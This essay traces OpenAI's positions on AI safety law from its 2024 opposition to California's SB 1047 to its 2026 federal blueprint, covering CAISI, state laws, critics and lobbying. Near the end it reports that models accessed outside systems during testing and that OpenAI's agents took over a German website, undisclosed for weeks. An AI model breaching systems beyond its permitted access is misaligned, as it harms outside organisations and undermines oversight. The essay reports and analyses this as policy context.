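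In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed testing OpenAI's motives by asking whether the company would support an identical federal law, enforced by the Justice Department, with the safety institute and NIST in place of California's agencies. A yes would have shown that OpenAI objected only to state control. Mowshowitz also quoted Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, asking Kwon how he did want AI regulated. Kwon's letter contains no answer to either question, since it lists no duties that federal law should impose on developers.

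### The case for waiting for federal standards

Some of the bill's strongest opponents were California Democrats in Congress. Eight of them, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August to oppose it. KQED reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the most detailed objections in a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that no one yet had standardized tests that could reliably show whether a model might cause a critical harm, so the bill would hold companies to guidance that did not exist. She feared that developers would stop sharing their models openly if they could be liable for what others did with them. She also thought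 the bill neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

Wiener replied that the California legislature was considering separate bills on those subjects, and that NIST had just published draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. He wrote that lawmakers would never pass a law if they waited until standards were completely clear. The final bill also depended less on settled science than Lofgren feared. It required developers only to consider federal guidance, and a court judging their care could have compared their protocols with those of similar companies. Lofgren's objection is stronger against the audits, which were to start in January 2026, a year before the state had to issue binding rules on how to conduct them.

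Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments improved the bill but still opposed it. They had often defended California's laws, including its privacy laws, against federal preemption, but said the state should defer to the federal government on this issue. To prevent AI-assisted weapons, they wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They also warned that a model released openly in another state would still reach California over the internet.

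The best case for the consistency of OpenAI's position is that, if regulators need reliable tests before they can set workable requirements, it makes sense to build up a federal testing institute first and oppose a state mandate for now. S. 4178 would have helped produce the tests that Lofgren found missing. But Kwon wrote about which government should act, and did not claim that it was too early for binding rules.

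It was also possible to support both S. 4178 and SB 1047. Two of the California bill's sponsors had signed the July letter asking Congress to authorize the institute. Saunders (2024) wanted binding rules from both levels of government. His written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September called for developers to share their test results and for Congress to create an independent oversight body, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. So OpenAI's two positions were compatible, but its support for the federal bills does not explain its opposition to the California one.

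### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that because it applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's text supports this objection, since it would not have covered a lethal model that cost $50 million to train from scratch.

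He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This objection is less convincing because, although a developer would have had to follow the protocol and audit rules whatever its model was used for, those rules were about preventing critical harms and did not restrict ordinary uses.

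Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He said he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He added that any such law had to rest on evidence about what AI systems could do, and cited the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks as an example of evidence-based work.

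## The bills' fate and OpenAI's changing position, October 2024 to December 2026

OpenAI kept supporting the federal bills after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. On 21 October 2024, three weeks after the veto, it signed a second coalition letter, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024). More than 60 signatories asked the party leaders in both chambers to authorize the institute before the end of the year. They named both S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 and left the House and Senate to agree on a text. They also asked for resources, which S. 4178 did not provide. Google and Anthropic signed this letter but not the July one, while the Future of Life Institute signed only in July.

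OpenAI was still asking for the institute in October, after California's SB 1047 had failed. This counts against the idea that it backed S. 4178 only to have an alternative to the California bill. But other states were likely to try bills of their own, and signing a letter takes little effort.

On 18 December 2024, the Senate placed S. 4178 on its calendar, the list of bills ready for a floor vote, but never voted on it. All three bills that OpenAI had endorsed lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

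### A new name and a second attempt

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, as Cruz had expected. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave its mission more emphasis on innovation and national security. The center continued testing models under voluntary agreements. Because no statute fixed the institute's name or purpose, Lutnick could change both without asking Congress.

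Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, the new version would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards and would again set up testbeds with the national laboratories. The release quotes eight supporters, all of them trade associations or policy groups. OpenAI is not among them, but neither is any other AI developer, so its absence is weak evidence of its view. In its main policy statements later in 2026, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI but did not mention this bill.

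Paul Lekas of SIIA, one of the eight supporters, said that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding. OpenAI's later proposals depend heavily on CAISI's capacity.

None of the three bills had become law by 3 August 2026. On that date, an AI legislation tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted measure, the Take It Down Act, which the Commerce Committee had approved on the same day as the three bills.

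### Preemption first, then state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI went further than it had in Kwon's letter. Commenting on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy, it proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily in return for relief from state AI laws. This was a new request, since S. 4178 would ordinarily have left state laws alone. Congress had passed no safety duties for frontier developers, so states would have lost the power to impose such duties with no federal ones to replace them. Of all OpenAI's positions, this one best fits the critics' claim that it wanted voluntary rules instead of binding ones.

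That August, OpenAI asked California for something similar. Lehane (2025) made the request in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. PYMNTS reported that he asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement, the memorandum of August 2024, which was not legally binding. Lehane's proposal would therefore have let OpenAI satisfy a binding state law with a commitment it could withdraw.

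In September 2025, before Congress had acted, Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act. OpenAI then began to support state bills. In April 2026 it backed Illinois SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for disasters. In May, however, it backed Illinois SB 315, which requires independent audits of developers.

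### The blueprint of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI set out the federal law it wanted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper appeared in the same week as a White House executive order on voluntary testing and a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI wrote that the world needed more than voluntary commitments, and gave particular attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

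The blueprint starts from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI called this approach reverse federalism, meaning that states pass similar laws first and Congress then adopts them as a national standard. Under the proposed federal law, developers would have to:

- test their models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of human control, misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and progress towards recursive self-improvement;
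- put safeguards in place, explain why any remaining risk is acceptable, and publish their safety frameworks;
- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large;
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models;
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and protect employees who raise concerns.

Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences", which OpenAI did not specify. OpenAI also wrote that the law should not give companies a blanket safe harbor from responsibility for severe harms. This is in some tension with its support for SB 3444 two months earlier, although a limit on liability is not necessarily a blanket exemption. Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still pass laws on matters such as children's safety and electricity.

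Congress would also authorize and fund CAISI, whose director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI would get faster hiring, classified computing facilities and help from the national security agencies. Once it had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

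Separately, assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the most advanced developers. They would look at models that the companies use only internally, which testing before public release could miss, and at progress towards recursive self-improvement.

| | S. 4178 in 2024 | OpenAI's 2026 blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing before release | Voluntary | Mandatory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
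| Federal power to block a release | None | None |
| Publication of federal test results | Optional in the April text, dropped in the substitute | Mandatory for the developer |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly for large developers |
| Duty to report incidents | None | For deployed models |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes |
| State frontier safety laws | Ordinarily unaffected | Preempted |
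| Money for the institute | None authorized | "Sufficient funding", with no figure |

Under the blueprint, unlike under S. 4178, a developer whose model can guide an untrained person through making a deadly pathogen would have to show the model to CAISI, publish what CAISI found, add appropriate safeguards and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. If the developer released the model with a weak explanation, CAISI could not stop it, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. The developer might have broken its duty to add safeguards, but the penalty would depend on details that OpenAI left to Congress.

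The blueprint would protect whistleblowers, which addresses one of the two complaints that Saunders and Kokotajlo made in 2024. It does not clearly address the other, that nothing in the federal proposals would stop a company from releasing a catastrophically dangerous product. It also partly answers Mowshowitz's 2024 question of whether OpenAI would accept SB 1047's terms in a federal law. By June 2026 OpenAI had accepted many of the same duties at the federal level, but it did not propose an explicit ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

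### Would the blueprint work?

The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan (2026) went through the proposal provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup that shares the blueprint's title. Her main worry was that if Congress preempted state laws first, developers could be free of them before the federal system worked. Congress can preempt state laws with a single vote, but CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests and certify assessors.

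OpenAI's text partly protects against this by placing preemption after a comprehensive framework is "in place". But a framework could be in place on paper long before CAISI was ready to test anything. Khan also recognized that Congress could copy SB 53's duties directly, so they would not have to lapse. The gap would mainly affect the newer parts, such as measuring recursive self-improvement, for which there is no agreed method.

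She also pointed out that the evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI, since a developer could release its model whenever CAISI ran late. Lekas's comparison with Britain makes this a practical concern, because an underfunded CAISI would miss deadlines, and each missed deadline would make the test optional. A deadline is still reasonable, because without one a slow agency could hold up a safe product indefinitely. Congress could reduce the problem by letting CAISI extend the deadline when early results were alarming, but OpenAI did not propose this.

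Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed stricter testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to Khan. So by June 2026 a direct competitor was willing to accept the power that OpenAI ruled out.

Mowshowitz was more favorable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, writing that the document far exceeded his expectations and could be the basis of a deal. He thought mandatory tests with a time limit were hard to object to. He also expected a truly alarming result to lead the government to act and the main developers to cooperate, whatever CAISI's formal powers. That is plausible in an obvious emergency, but less reassuring when the evidence is disputed and a rival is about to release its own model.

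He worried mostly about replacing state law with federal law. Fines of a million dollars would not deter companies of this size, and the federal government could enforce the law selectively or not at all. Congress might weaken the state rules, which he already considered weak, and then ignore the subject for years. If it had preempted every state law on frontier risk by then, no state could fill the gap. He suggested that preemption should cover only the duties Congress had adopted. That would answer much of his objection and part of Khan's, but would provide somewhat less uniformity than OpenAI wanted.

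### From reverse federalism to mandatory national rules

On 15 July, Lehane (2026) explained the state side of this strategy in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He said state laws should share three core elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He listed whistleblower protection among the duties for a federal law, but not among the core elements for state laws.

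Lehane also warned states against "mission creep". He thought states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. Kwon had made almost the same argument against SB 1047, but OpenAI now accepted binding state laws on frontier safety, provided they stayed close to a common model.

In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the company had originally opposed the law. In September Lehane described one of the requested rules, which would require developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing.

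Lehane's September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and asked Congress to pass it before adjourning. The post followed shortly after a series of failures. According to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), models from several developers had accessed outside systems during testing. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website, and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

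These incidents exposed a weakness in the June blueprint, which proposed incident reports only for deployed models. If a model broke into another company's systems during testing, its developer might not have had to report it. The September post extended the duty to notify victims so that it covered development and testing. Lehane also wrote that the law should require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, and that governments should agree on when development should slow or stop.

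Lehane's post does not mention CAISI or propose any new power for it, and it refers readers to the June blueprint for the federal framework. The Next Web listed mandatory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's demands, but Lehane described such a test as OpenAI's own practice, which it applied to its Astra model before using the model more widely inside the company. As of September, then, OpenAI still wanted developers to make the final decision on release.

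On the same day OpenAI endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813 sets up a process for recognizing independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 sets registration and independence requirements for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, to reduce the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons.

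Lehane wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. But the legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement could only affect whether Newsom signed them. He signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that same week. Endorsing the bills while legislators were still negotiating them would have been better evidence of commitment.

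OpenAI also backed part of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, and would replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that Lehane had endorsed the audit requirement, and called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. OpenAI had already proposed such audits in June.

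OpenAI's position in the Senate was less demanding. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

Republican Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that Congress could not pass an AI bill before the November elections and probably could not in the lame-duck session between the elections and the new Congress. On 1 November, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to use that session to promote mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems. Lehane said these would keep people in control of the technology, but did not explain who would set the limits or what would happen to a company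 that exceeded them. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, as S. 4178 did two years earlier.

### Two readings of the change

OpenAI says its policy changed because the technology did. In 2024 Kwon listed no duties that a federal law should impose. Two years later the company was asking for mandatory testing, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and it had revised its view of particular bills. The best evidence for this explanation is that OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened with a duty covering a kind of failure that had just embarrassed it. If OpenAI had only wanted lighter rules, it could have left the law as it was.

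A sceptic might say that OpenAI always wanted rules that suited it and changed only what it would offer in return. The Next Web argued that large developers already did everything on the September list, so a federal law would cost them little and burden smaller competitors. Lehane's proposal partly answers this objection because it would cover only the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. But Khan noted that a growing company would still face the costs of audits and evaluations once it reached that level. A law that requires what companies already do is still useful, because they can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient.

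State laws also help explain the timing. In 2024 no state had a frontier safety law for Congress to displace, so OpenAI could oppose SB 1047 and offer only voluntary measures instead. By mid-2026 California and New York had binding laws, and Illinois was about to have one. Congress was unlikely to replace them with a voluntary scheme, so a company that wanted one national standard had to accept some mandatory duties. AI capabilities also grew over those two years, so the dates alone cannot show which pressure mattered more.

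Critics also pointed to the political spending of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The Next Web reported that he personally funds Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against state AI rules and pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, compared this with Lehane's praise for state legislation. She argued that the positions no longer contradict each other once one considers OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules, and that the constant among them is who writes the rules.

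The money is Brockman's, so it is not direct evidence of company policy. It could still affect whether OpenAI's proposals become law, since candidates who win with the group's help may support preemption without the duties OpenAI attached to it. Mowshowitz would be satisfied with the blueprint if it became the position of both OpenAI and the political groups OpenAI supports.
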